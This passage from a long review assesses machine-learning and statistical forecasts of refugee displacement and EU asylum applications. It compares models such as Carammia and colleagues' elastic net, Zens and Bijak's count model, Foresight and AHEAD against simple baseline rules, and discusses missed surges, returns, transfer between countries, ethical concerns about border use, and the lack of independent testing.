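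Twelve months of data give the model only about 52 rows, while the candidate inputs can run into the hundreds. The penalties limit overfitting but cannot rule it out. The third step is also prone to error, because the program forecasts the inputs from only their last 12 weeks. For example, a wrong forecast of next month's border detections introduces error into the forecast of applications.

### Errors for particular pairs

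Carammia and colleagues ran a hindcast for every week from 30 April 2017 to 1 September 2019. They compared their model with a simpler one, ARIMA, which forecasts applications from recent application numbers and its own recent forecast errors. For Syrians in Germany, one of the largest flows in Europe, their model's average error was 7 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for ARIMA.

The preprint (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2020) gives results for 70 flows. The table shows some of the larger ones, with the average error as a percentage and as a number of applications over four weeks.

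| Applicants and destination | Elastic net | ARIMA | Elastic net, applications | ARIMA, applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrians in Germany | 7.0% | 15.2% | 113 | 301 |
| Afghans in Germany | 15.0% | 17.0% | 118 | 129 |
| Venezuelans in Spain | −6.0% | −13.3% | −214 | −296 |
| Nigerians in Italy | 26.9% | 26.4% | 134 | 99 |
| Syrians in Spain | 47.5% | 29.2% | 60 | −11 |

The system's forecasts of Syrian applications in Spain were nearly 50 per cent too high on average, and ARIMA was clearly better. Nigerian applications in Italy were also hard to forecast, and the data on events, searches and borders did not improve those forecasts.

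Some of the average errors in the table are negative, so forecasts that are too low must cancel out forecasts that are too high. If one forecast is 40 per cent too high and the next is 40 per cent too low, their average error is zero. The 7 per cent for Syrians in Germany therefore means that the forecasts were somewhat too high on average. The typical miss must have been at least that large and was probably larger.

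Low bias is still useful to an office that hires caseworkers for a whole year, because it can accept forecast errors that cancel out over the year. But someone finding beds for next month needs to know the typical size of the error, which the preprint's table does not give.

The overall ratings have the same problem. Of the 43 pairs with enough applications to judge, Carammia and colleagues rated the elastic net's forecasts "very good" for 30 and ARIMA's for 11. A pair could earn that rating with an average error below 10 per cent, even if individual misses were large. The researchers also note that nearly all forecasts for Syrians in Germany stayed within a band around the moving average of applications, but this test is lenient because a forecast equal to the moving average would always pass.

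ARIMA may also have been a weak baseline. The version tested assumes a series fluctuates around a fixed average. Applications had fallen steeply after 2016, so the average from earlier months was too high, which could explain why ARIMA overestimated Syrian applications in Germany by 15 per cent. A no-change forecast would have adjusted to the lower level at once, but the preprint's tables do not include one.

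The most striking result was the elastic net's forecast of Afghan applications across the EU+ in the four weeks after 30 December 2018. It forecast 3,445 applications and ARIMA forecast 2,826, while the actual number was 3,424. This period is difficult to forecast because applications always dip at the end of the year and then recover. The elastic net had only one earlier New Year in its training data, so its error of just 21 applications was probably due in good part to luck.

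### When the relationships change

The system retrains every week on the latest 12 months of data, so old relationships gradually drop out. In the first part of the test, the best predictors of Syrian applications in Germany included the recognition rate in Greece and searches in Syria about Egypt and refugees. In the summer of 2018, the main predictors became searches about Greece, Germany, Lebanon and passports, along with economic events in Syria and events in Turkey.

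Carammia and colleagues interpret the switch as a change in the migration process itself. They may be right, but a model that selects from many similar inputs using 52 weeks of data will also change its selection by chance. It would have been useful to repeat the weekly retraining with past applications as the only input. If the errors barely changed, the system's accuracy would come from adapting quickly, and the searches and news events would add little.

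The model also takes time to adapt, because ten weeks after a sudden change, about 42 of the 52 weeks in its training data still come from before it. The largest errors for Syrians in Germany came mainly at the start of the test, when the training data still included the decline that followed the agreement with Türkiye. With a shorter window, the model would adapt faster but have even fewer rows for choosing among the inputs. The researchers say that the model usually follows a change after a short delay and occasionally anticipates one, as it did around June 2018 and June 2019.

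### Forecasting up to a year ahead

A forecast four weeks ahead gives agencies enough time to move staff between offices, but not to open a reception centre. *Forecasting bilateral asylum seeker flows with high-dimensional data and machine learning techniques* (Boss, Groeger and colleagues, 2024) forecasts monthly asylum applications in the EU from 157 countries of origin. Its best model averages the predictions of a random forest and a gradient-boosting model. On data outside the training set, this model was more accurate than a no-change forecast at horizons of 3 to 12 months.

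A no-change forecast is a more demanding baseline than ARIMA with a fixed average, but it also becomes less accurate as the horizon lengthens, so there is more room to improve on it at 12 months than at one. An average over the past year would have been a good second baseline, as it was in Somalia.

For the largest flows, a model that used only Google searches also beat the no-change forecast. This is encouraging for practical use because search data cover most countries, but it does not mean that searches alone were as good as the full set of inputs. The limit to large flows makes sense given Google's minimum search volume, but it means that searches help least with small flows, including those that may be about to grow.

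### Forecasting without outside data

Zens and Bijak (2026), in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, question whether complex models with many inputs are worth the trouble. Each EU country has only about 200 months of data, and inputs such as searches and news events are hard to keep up to date and comparable across countries. Their own model uses nothing but past applications:

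$$y_{it}\sim\text{Poisson}(e^{z_{it}}),\qquad z_{it}=a_{it}+\sum_q\lambda_{iq}f_{qt}$$

- $y_{it}$ is the number of applications in country $i$ in month $t$, and $z_{it}$ is the underlying level on a logarithmic scale.
- $a_{it}$ is the part of that level that belongs to the country alone, such as the effect of its asylum laws.
- $f_{qt}$ are influences that several countries share, such as a war, and $\lambda_{iq}$ measures how strongly each one affects country $i$.

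Both parts follow a random walk, so the model's central forecast for next month is close to this month's level. The model also gives a range around that forecast, which is wider in turbulent periods than in calm ones.

The range matters because a shortage of beds does more harm than a surplus. Zens and Bijak account for this partly by scoring the forecast of the level that applications should exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The forecast gets 0.95 penalty points for each application above that level and 0.05 for each application short of it. If the level is 1,000, a month with 1,200 applications adds 190 penalty points and a month with 800 adds only 10.

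The tests covered 100 starting months for each of the 27 EU countries, with the last forecasts reaching February 2026. One month ahead, the best versions of the model reduced this score by about 25 per cent on average, compared with a simpler random walk that treated each country separately. The reduction was 62 per cent for France and 59 per cent for Spain, but only 2.5 per cent for Finland. On a score for the whole range of outcomes, the average improvement was about 10 per cent.

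These gains are somewhat overstated. Zens and Bijak tried 57 versions of the model and reported the best one for each country, which they chose using the same months they tested on. The simpler random walk was one of the 57, so the best version could never do worse than it. An agency would have to choose a version before knowing the outcomes, and no single version was best for every country, horizon and purpose.

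The forecast ranges were reliable at short horizons. One month ahead, applications stayed below the 95 per cent level about 94.8 per cent of the time. Six months ahead, they did so 97 per cent of the time, so the ranges were too wide. An agency that followed them would prepare more places than it intended.

The results are also evidence against modelling every pair of countries in isolation. For 26 of the 27 countries, the version that scored best overall included at least one influence shared with other countries. When one country tightens its rules, some people may apply in a neighbouring country instead. Carammia and colleagues partly allow for this by including recognition rates from other countries, but a model that estimates all the countries together can learn from their movements directly. Nobody seems to have tested the three approaches on the same months, which would show whether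 searches and news events improve on forecasts from past applications alone.

### What the EU's asylum agency uses

The EUAA monitors asylum applications, online searches and events, and issues alerts when they change sharply. One of its methods adds up small deviations over time. Suppose that 1,000 people normally apply each week and an alert requires a total excess of 250. If 1,050, 1,100 and 1,150 people apply in three successive weeks, the total excess rises from 50 to 150 to 300, and the third week triggers an alert even though no single week's excess reached 250. The agency adapted this method from the research behind *Toward an early warning system for monitoring asylum-related migration flows in Europe*, which argues that asylum flows are too volatile for standard forecasts to guide decisions.

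Melachrinos and colleagues show that such alerts often came before rises in Syrian applications between 2012 and 2018, but do not count the false alarms. The agency also combines news events into a Push Factor Index for each country of origin. For African countries, the index correlated with applications in 2016 and 2017 but less strongly in 2018 and 2019, possibly because Libya's coast guard was intercepting more boats, so fewer of the people who left reached Europe to apply.

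It is less clear whether the agency relies on machine-learning forecasts. In 2023, Melachrinos and colleagues wrote that the agency had recently developed the elastic-net system. Angenendt and Koch wrote in *Migration forecasting* (2024) that the agency's models were still in development and that none of the EU's forecasting tools was ready for use. The OECD's 2026 handbook on migration forecasting lists the agency's "Early Warning and Forecasting approach" as part of the EU's early-warning framework. Gudur states in *Efficiency at What Cost?*, a 2026 think-tank paper, that the agency forecasts applications with machine learning, but cites only the 2023 description.

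Outsiders can't settle the question because the EUAA restricts many of its analyses to staff of the European Commission, certain EU agencies and national asylum authorities, according to its website. The agency does not appear to have published a comparison of its live forecasts with later applications.

### The fall in Syrian applications

The end of the Assad government in December 2024 would have been a good test of forecasting models. About 16,000 Syrians applied for asylum in the EU+ in October 2024 and 3,100 in May 2025, according to The African Courier's *EU asylum applications drop sharply, Germany no longer lead destination*. The EUAA reports that Syrian applications for all of 2025 fell by 72 per cent to around 42,000. That implies roughly 150,000 in 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been about 3.6 times the actual number for 2025.

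A simple rule that predicts no change could have done much better at a horizon of four weeks. If the decline from October to May had been steady, applications would have fallen by about 21 per cent a month, and the rule's forecasts would have been about 26 per cent too high each time. If most of the drop came within a single month, the forecast for that month would have been far too high, but later ones would have been more accurate.

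An elastic net trained on the previous 12 months might have taken longer to recover. In January 2025, nearly all its training data would have come from when Assad was in power. The offensive that removed him probably also raised the model's conflict inputs just before applications collapsed. The recognition rate for Syrians would have been unreliable too, because asylum offices decided far fewer of their cases in 2025. Zens and Bijak's random walk uses none of these inputs, and their test period includes the collapse, but their published scores average errors from the collapse with those from calmer years.

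Total applications in the EU+ fell by 114,000 in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and Syrians accounted for only about 50,000 of that decline. At the time, the European Union Agency for Asylum said that European policy had hardly contributed, according to Daily Sabah's *EU sees 23% drop in asylum applications in 1st half of 2025*. In its review of the full year, *Latest Asylum Trends 2025* (2026), the agency reported that applications had fallen by about a fifth and no longer pointed to a single cause.

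### Reception or border control

A government can use the same forecast of more asylum seekers next month to open more shelters or to try to stop people from arriving. Angenendt and Koch fear that governments or political parties could use forecasts to present refugees as a threat, and that this could lead to closed border crossings or racist attacks on particular nationalities. They add that governments may use forecasts to justify decisions they have already made or to appear in control.

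One example of this dispute concerned ITFLOWS, a research project that the EU funded from 2020 to 2023. Its researchers built the EUMigraTool to forecast migration to Europe and to identify possible tensions between migrants and residents. Critics worried that governments or Frontex, the EU's border agency, could use such a tool to keep people out. The developers replied that they had designed it for organisations that receive and support migrants, and that it worked with aggregated data instead of tracking individuals.

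Using data that does not identify individuals addresses concerns about privacy better than concerns about borders, because a government can close a crossing with only an estimate of how many people are coming and from where. Angenendt and Koch therefore argue that data protection should cover groups as well as individuals. They also point out that displaced people have no clear right to object when researchers use their data to train a model, or to obtain redress if a forecast harms them.

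The developers' stated purpose deserves some weight, because forecasts can help asylum seekers. When the elastic-net model came out, the EUAA (2022) said that it aimed to help countries process applications quickly and fairly and plan proper reception. Europe was badly unprepared in 2015, and the people who arrived suffered for it. But governments that receive the forecasts do not have to use them for that purpose, and the EUAA's access restrictions do little to reduce this risk. They keep its analyses from aid groups that could use them to prepare, while the governments that control the borders can still see them.

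The risk also depends on what a model forecasts. Forecasts of next month's asylum applications in a country are mainly useful for planning staffing and housing, while forecasts of border crossings are easier to use for border control. Minora and De Rigo (2025) combine machine learning with the judgement of migration experts to forecast illegal crossings on five routes to Europe one year ahead. They designed their method for the EU's new Pact on Migration and Asylum, which includes both stricter border procedures and a scheme for sharing responsibility for asylum seekers among member states, so even these forecasts could support either.

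Border control would also make the forecasts harder to check, much as early action did in Akobo. If few people apply after a government closes a route, the model may have been wrong or the closure may have worked. People who could not cross would still be displaced, but they would not appear in Europe's asylum figures.

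## The cases compared: gains over simple rules and recurring failures

Developers of displacement models use many different measures of error, so their results are hard to compare directly. Dividing a model's error by that of a simple rule on the same cases gives a rough common yardstick:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{simple rule's error}}$$

The table compares the best model with the best simple rule from each published test. A gain of 10 per cent means the model's error is a tenth smaller than the rule's. A negative gain means the rule was more accurate.

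| Model and setting | Target and horizon | Test | Model's error | Simple rule's error | Gain | Live forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, Somalia | Arrivals per region, 1 month | Hindcast | 6,288 people | 6,437 people | 2% | None |
| The same, Somalia | Arrivals per region, 3 months | Hindcast | 6,669 people | 6,512 people | −2% | None |
| Huynh and Basu, Syria | Flow per route, 1 month | Hindcast | 9,577 people | 10,587 people | 10% | None |
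| The same, Yemen | Flow per route, 1 month | Hindcast | 1,140 people | 1,332 people | 14% | None |
| AHEAD, Burkina Faso | IDPs per province, 4 months | Hindcast | 15% | 21% | 29% | Yes, no scores published |
| Foresight, Afghanistan | Displaced people, 1 year | Hindcast | 8% | 11.2% | 29% | Yes |
| Foresight, Myanmar | Displaced people, 1 year | Hindcast | 10% | 15.4% | 35% | Yes |
| Foresight, 123 response plans | Displaced people, 1 year | Mostly hindcasts | 19% | 23% (planners) | 17% | Yes |
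| Foresight, world total for 2025 | Displaced people, 1 year | Live | About 8% | 4–5% | Error nearly double | Yes |
| Flee, Burundi, Central African Republic and Mali | Refugees per camp, 300–820 days | Past wars, true total given | Ratios only | Ratios only | 6%, 29% and 49% | Tigray, no scores published |
| UNHCR grid model, 25 African countries | Events above 500 people, 6 months | Hindcast | Misses up to 47% | Misses about 53% | About 11% | Internal |
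| Henningsen, 219 countries | Risk category, 1–6 months | Hindcast | Log loss of 0.26–0.31 | Not published | – | None published |
| World Bank, Uganda | Change in arrivals, 4–6 months | Unseen data | "Over 80%" accurate | Not published | – | Planned |
| Mehrab and colleagues, Ukraine | Refugees, 2 weeks | Past fortnight, forecast attacks | 28% | Not published | – | None |
| Carammia and colleagues, Syrians in Germany | Asylum applications, 4 weeks | Hindcast | 7.0% | 15.2% (ARIMA) | 54% | Unclear |
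| Zens and Bijak, 27 EU countries | High-end asylum forecast, 1 month | Hindcast | Penalty score | Penalty score | 25% | None |

Foresight's 17 per cent gain is measured against the planners who wrote humanitarian response plans, and a no-change forecast might have done better or worse than they did. The 54 per cent gain for Syrians in Germany is measured against ARIMA and compares average errors, in which high and low misses cancel out. The grid model's row shows missed events, and the simple rule's share is estimated from the rule's published score.

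### Why the gains do not form a ranking

AHEAD's gain of 29 per cent is not directly comparable with the 2 per cent in Somalia, because AHEAD was tested against only two simple rules and the Somali models against 70. Against the no-change forecast alone, the best Somali model would have had a gain of 27 per cent.

The gain also depends on the error measure. Huynh and Basu reported the average size of the error, in number of people, as well as the RMSE. The table shows their random forest's gain on each measure and the simple rule that came closest.

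| Measure | Syria | Best rule in Syria | Yemen | Best rule in Yemen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 10% | Historical mean | 14% | Historical mean |
| Average miss | 13% | No-change | 14% | Historical mean |
| RMSE of logarithms | 26% | No-change | 17% | No-change |

Using the best model from each study also relies on some hindsight. In Yemen, the random forest had a gain of 14 per cent, but the perceptron was 19 per cent worse than the historical mean on the same data. In Somalia, the gains one month ahead ranged from −22 per cent for a single decision tree to 2 per cent for the perceptron. A team that had picked the model with the lowest training error would have used the LSTM, which had a gain of −2 per cent. The results for Syria are more reassuring, because all six learned models beat both simple rules, by 3 to 10 per cent.

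The tests also differ in difficulty and size. Flee received the true number of refugees for every day of the war. AHEAD's 315 forecasts cover only seven dates. Foresight's results for Myanmar come from about ten forecasts, so one bad year could change its gain there considerably.

### Past displacement as a predictor

Recent displacement is among the strongest predictors in most of the cases. The previous month's flow ranked first in Syria and Yemen, and the number of refugees already abroad ranked first in UNHCR's 2023 country model. In Somalia, an average of past arrivals did about as well as models that also used data on violence, prices and rivers. Zens and Bijak forecast asylum applications from past applications alone.

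The start of the war in Ukraine was an exception. The best early predictors were the tone of the news and newspaper coverage of health, and the previous week's flow became useful only later. Flee is another exception because its movement rules don't use past arrivals.

Some other inputs also change slowly. UNHCR's grid model includes estimates of food security, and UNHCR found that these depended strongly on the previous month's level. Such an input can help identify places that people leave every month, but it is less likely to show when many more will leave.

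Few developers have run the same model with and without the other data to measure how much those data add. In UNHCR's grid model, climate data raised the score for large events by at most 5 per cent. More inputs can also make a model worse. Henningsen condensed 95 inputs into five combined measures that kept about 90 per cent of their variation, and models using these five consistently beat models using all 95.

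### Missed surges

Most of the models do worst when displacement rises fastest. Kjærum and Madsen report a correlation of 0.74 between the relative increase in displacement and the size of AHEAD's error. Foresight missed the flight of the Rohingya and the wars in Ukraine and Sudan. The models for Somalia, Syria and Yemen missed spikes in months when fighting was already under way.

The models predict some increases. AHEAD gave a warning before two-thirds of the rises above 1,200 people. Up to six months ahead, UNHCR's grid model correctly predicts about 53 per cent of large events, 85 per cent of medium ones and 99 per cent of small ones. For forecasts three months ahead, UNHCR graded accuracy as high in all 5,320 cells without displacement, 83 per cent of those with medium displacement and 74 per cent of those with high displacement. But many large events continue an existing crisis, so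 UNHCR's figures do not measure how well its model predicts new surges.

Some misses are unavoidable when a model has to give a single number. Suppose that a region has a 10 per cent chance of 50,000 arrivals next month and will otherwise receive 3,000. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average:

$$0.1 \times 50{,}000 + 0.9 \times 3{,}000 = 7{,}700$$

If the surge happens, this forecast will be 42,300 too low, even though the model estimated the risk correctly. An agency would learn more from the 10 per cent probability of a surge than from the forecast.

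Developers can also penalise forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz suggest this for some settings, and mention an aid worker who would rather destroy expired medical supplies than run short. Zens and Bijak's score is similar.

Changing the penalty gives a model no new information about when a surge will come. *VECMAtk*, a paper on software for testing simulations such as Flee, says displacement is difficult to forecast because wars are often unpredictable and many displacement datasets are small and incomplete. Developers need better conflict forecasts if the main obstacle is the unpredictability of wars, or more examples of surges if it is the lack of data.

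#### Conflict is hard to forecast

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from Ukraine. In Mehrab and colleagues' two-week test, the error was 8 per cent when the model used recorded attacks and 28 per cent when it used forecast ones, so most of the larger error came from the conflict forecast.

South Sudan shows how a local conflict forecast can go wrong. In the five years before the war, about half of the conflict events occurred in five of the 25 places that Xue and colleagues studied. They suggest that this led their model to predict fighting in the same few places and miss its spread. The training data also contained too little conflict because it came from the more peaceful years before the wars. The model still had some skill at predicting when conflict would first reach a place, and beat random guessing in 75 per cent of places across the four wars.

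Better information about conflict does not always improve a displacement forecast. When Xue and colleagues replaced recorded conflict with forecast conflict, the Flee model's error fell in 12 of 16 comparisons. This result is weak evidence about surges, because Flee did not predict the total number of refugees.

Conflict is also only one cause of displacement. In Somalia, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz attribute 33 per cent of displacement to conflict, 22 per cent to drought, 16 per cent to economic factors and 5 per cent to evictions. A perfect forecast of conflict would therefore still have left much of the displacement unexplained.

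Henningsen argues that models can now forecast conflict with high accuracy, and that it is harder to know which events will make many people leave. The first claim seems too optimistic for forecasts of daily fighting in particular towns, since Xue and colleagues' model did about as well as guessing in Mali and South Sudan. Forecasts for whole countries and months are easier. The second claim is convincing, and UNHCR also points out that the same escalation can cause flight in one area and little movement in another, partly because people differ in their social networks and access to support.

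#### There are few surges to learn from

Henningsen's dataset has 10,074 rows, each covering one country in one month. If 3 per cent of them are sudden increases, there are only about 300 examples worldwide, and some of those come from the same crisis. In UNHCR's grid data, fewer than 0.3 per cent of rows are large events.

Past surges can also be too small to prepare a model for the next one. Among the grid cells with any recorded displacement, 47 per cent have reached their monthly peak since 2018, and 33 per cent reached it between 2021 and 2025. A model trained on earlier years would have had no examples of figures that high in those cells. UNHCR reduces this problem by using broad categories, which put 600 people and 6,000 people in the same group.

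Several results fit the view that having too few examples makes predictions worse. The LSTM in Somalia memorised the spikes in its training data and failed to predict later ones. UNHCR's 2023 country model did much worse in testing than in training after its developers added artificial surges. The grid model did best in countries with more past cases, although that was not their only advantage.

Kjærum and Madsen suggest training a model only on surges, or predicting whether displacement will rise by more than, for example, 500,000 people. A model trained only on surges might estimate how large one will become, but it could not learn to predict when one will occur because it would have no quiet periods for comparison. A threshold of 500,000 would suit national planning but leave very few examples to train on. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz propose borrowing methods for extreme events from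 environmental and financial modelling. Although designed for rare events, these methods would still need data on past surges.

Researchers could test the two explanations by repeating their hindcasts with the actual violence in the target month. If a model still missed the surges, poor conflict forecasts could not be the main reason. The explanations probably apply to different surges. Foresight missed the wars in Ukraine and Sudan mainly because its data gave no indication that they were coming. In Burkina Faso and Somalia, ACLED was already recording the fighting, so the shortage of past surges and the loose link between violence and flight probably mattered more.

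### Returns

Most of the models forecast only how many people will leave or arrive. UNHCR's grid and country models count people who flee abroad, and in the Ukrainian simulation people who have fled can never go home. Foresight and AHEAD forecast the number of people displaced at a given time, which falls when people return, but they do not forecast returns separately.

Foresight forecast that the number of displaced people would rise by 4.2 million in 2025, its highest forecast since 2021, according to Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement*. The world total instead fell, partly because people returned home. Planners' forecasts for Syria were much closer.

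There are partial exceptions. IOM's 2023 projections for Somalia covered returns as well as displacement. The Facebook nowcast for Ukraine could detect people coming back to a region, but it could wrongly count a restored internet connection as a return.

A model of returns would need records of people going home, because a refugee register can also shrink when staff remove old entries. UNHCR recommends that agencies use its grid forecasts alongside surveys of refugees' intentions to return. These surveys may help, but they were an unreliable guide to returns in Syria.

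### How far ahead and with how much data

Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz ended their 2022 paper with three open questions: how far ahead displacement is predictable, how much data a model needs, and whether models work across borders.

The evidence comes mostly from crises that had already begun, and it shows the models doing worse the further ahead they forecast. The Somali models had a small advantage over simple rules at one month but lost it by three months. In Foresight's first test, its advantage in Myanmar fell from 46 per cent in the first year to 10 per cent in the third. The grid model's score for large events fell from 0.87 at one month ahead to 0.49 at six months.

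A model can become less accurate at longer horizons while its lead over a simple rule grows. The grid model's score was 1.6 times that of the no-change forecast at one month and 2.2 times at six months. The lead grew because the no-change forecast's score fell faster than the model's did. Someone deciding whether to send supplies needs to know how often the warnings are right, which these ratios don't measure.

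Some results barely change with the forecast horizon. At the highest threshold in Henningsen's model, the log loss improved slightly, from 0.19 one month ahead to 0.17 six months ahead. This probably reflects countries keeping the same status from month to month and some chance variation in a short test.

None of the cases shows how much data a model needs. The best gain over simple rules was 2 per cent with 116 months of Somali data (including the test period) and 10 per cent with only 24 months of Syrian data. But the Syrian data covered many more routes, and the models there were compared with weaker simple rules. Older data can also make forecasts worse when conditions change, which is why the elastic-net system for asylum applications uses only the latest 12 months.

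The number of crises in the data probably matters more than the number of rows. Developers could measure the effect of a longer history by training the same model on two, five and ten years of data and testing each version on the same later months. The test would help agencies because long records are rare. By March 2021, IOM had completed 120 rounds of data collection in Iraq but only five in the Philippines, all after natural disasters.

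### Transfer between countries

Several models already learn from many countries at once. UNHCR's grid model covers 25 countries, Foresight covers 27 and Henningsen's model covers 219. But no published study, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to have directly tested whether any of these models can forecast displacement in a country that was not in its training data. That ability would matter most in a new crisis.

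Training a model on many countries does not show whether it would work in a country it was not trained on. If the grid model's training data include earlier years from Burundi, its good results there may come from what it learned about Burundi. UNHCR already has data for all 25 countries in the same format, so it could train the model on 24, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each country. If the model still beat the simple rules, it would have learned something more general about flight.

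Flee provides the closest evidence, because its developers have applied the same hand-set rules to ten past conflicts. Average errors were 0.38 to 0.45, so the rules can produce rough estimates in different settings. But a change that helped in Burundi made the results for Mali much worse, and the tests did not compare Flee with a simple rule.

The Danish Refugee Council had to use a relationship estimated from 25 countries in its Foresight scenarios for Myanmar, because the estimates for Myanmar alone were too weak. Published accuracy figures for AHEAD cover only Burkina Faso, while its programme covers seven countries, including Myanmar and Yemen, according to Anticipation Hub. Retraining the model on local data would reduce the risk of error in the other countries, but it would still need separate tests in each one, because the relationship between violence and displacement may differ.

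Some methods need extra work before they can be used in a new country. The Georgetown researchers had to compile new word lists when they moved from Iraq to Venezuela, and the elastic-net system fits a separate model for every pair of countries. These designs can account for local differences but cannot forecast displacement in a country without past data.

### The lack of independent testing

Nearly all the gains in the table come from hindcasts run by the models' developers. Even honest developers may favour their own model, because they choose the test period, the error measure and the simple rules it is compared with.

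*Data-Driven Forecasting of Refugee Displacement Using Machine and Deep Learning Models*, by Sani, Hasan and colleagues, shows how much the choice of test can matter. The team trained its models on 80 per cent of 506 UNHCR records of refugees and asylum seekers and tested them on the rest. A combination of three boosted models achieved an R² of 0.989, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When the team split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, the same model's average R² fell to 0.397, and its root-mean-square error rose from about 19,000 people to 158,000.

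Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the model was highly overfit, and another model did better in the stricter test, with an average R² of 0.88. But their abstract reports the 0.989 and omits the 0.397. They do not say that either test used earlier data to predict later data, so even the stricter test may overstate how well the models would forecast. For some models, they also removed extreme values, which may have included the largest displacements.

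A few outside checks exist. The Centre for Humanitarian Data reviewed Foresight but relied on the developers' accuracy figures. Huang and Unwin used Flee's data to test a competing model, which is closer to an independent test. Easton-Calabria's evaluation of AHEAD's pilots was qualitative, so it cannot establish how accurate the forecasts were.

Outsiders could now repeat some of the tests, because Huynh and Basu published their data and code, and Kjærum and Madsen published those for AHEAD. The Somalia tests would be harder to repeat. UNHCR initially shared the sensitive monthly records in a secure file, and the researchers had to aggregate them before moving them to a shared server. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz recognise that this makes their work harder to reproduce.

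A shared benchmark would allow a fairer comparison. Its organisers could choose a set of districts and months, give every team only the data available on each forecast date, and compare all the models with a no-change forecast and an average. They would also need to score surges and returns separately. Researchers do not appear to have set one up for displacement, and no review from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run several of these models on the same cases.

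Live forecasts could provide some of the missing evidence sooner. The Danish Refugee Council has published Foresight's forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and WFP shows AHEAD's three-month forecasts on a dashboard. UNHCR retrains its grid model every three months and displays the forecasts internally. If these organisations kept every forecast and the data behind it, an outside team could compare the forecasts with what happened and with the predictions of simple rules.
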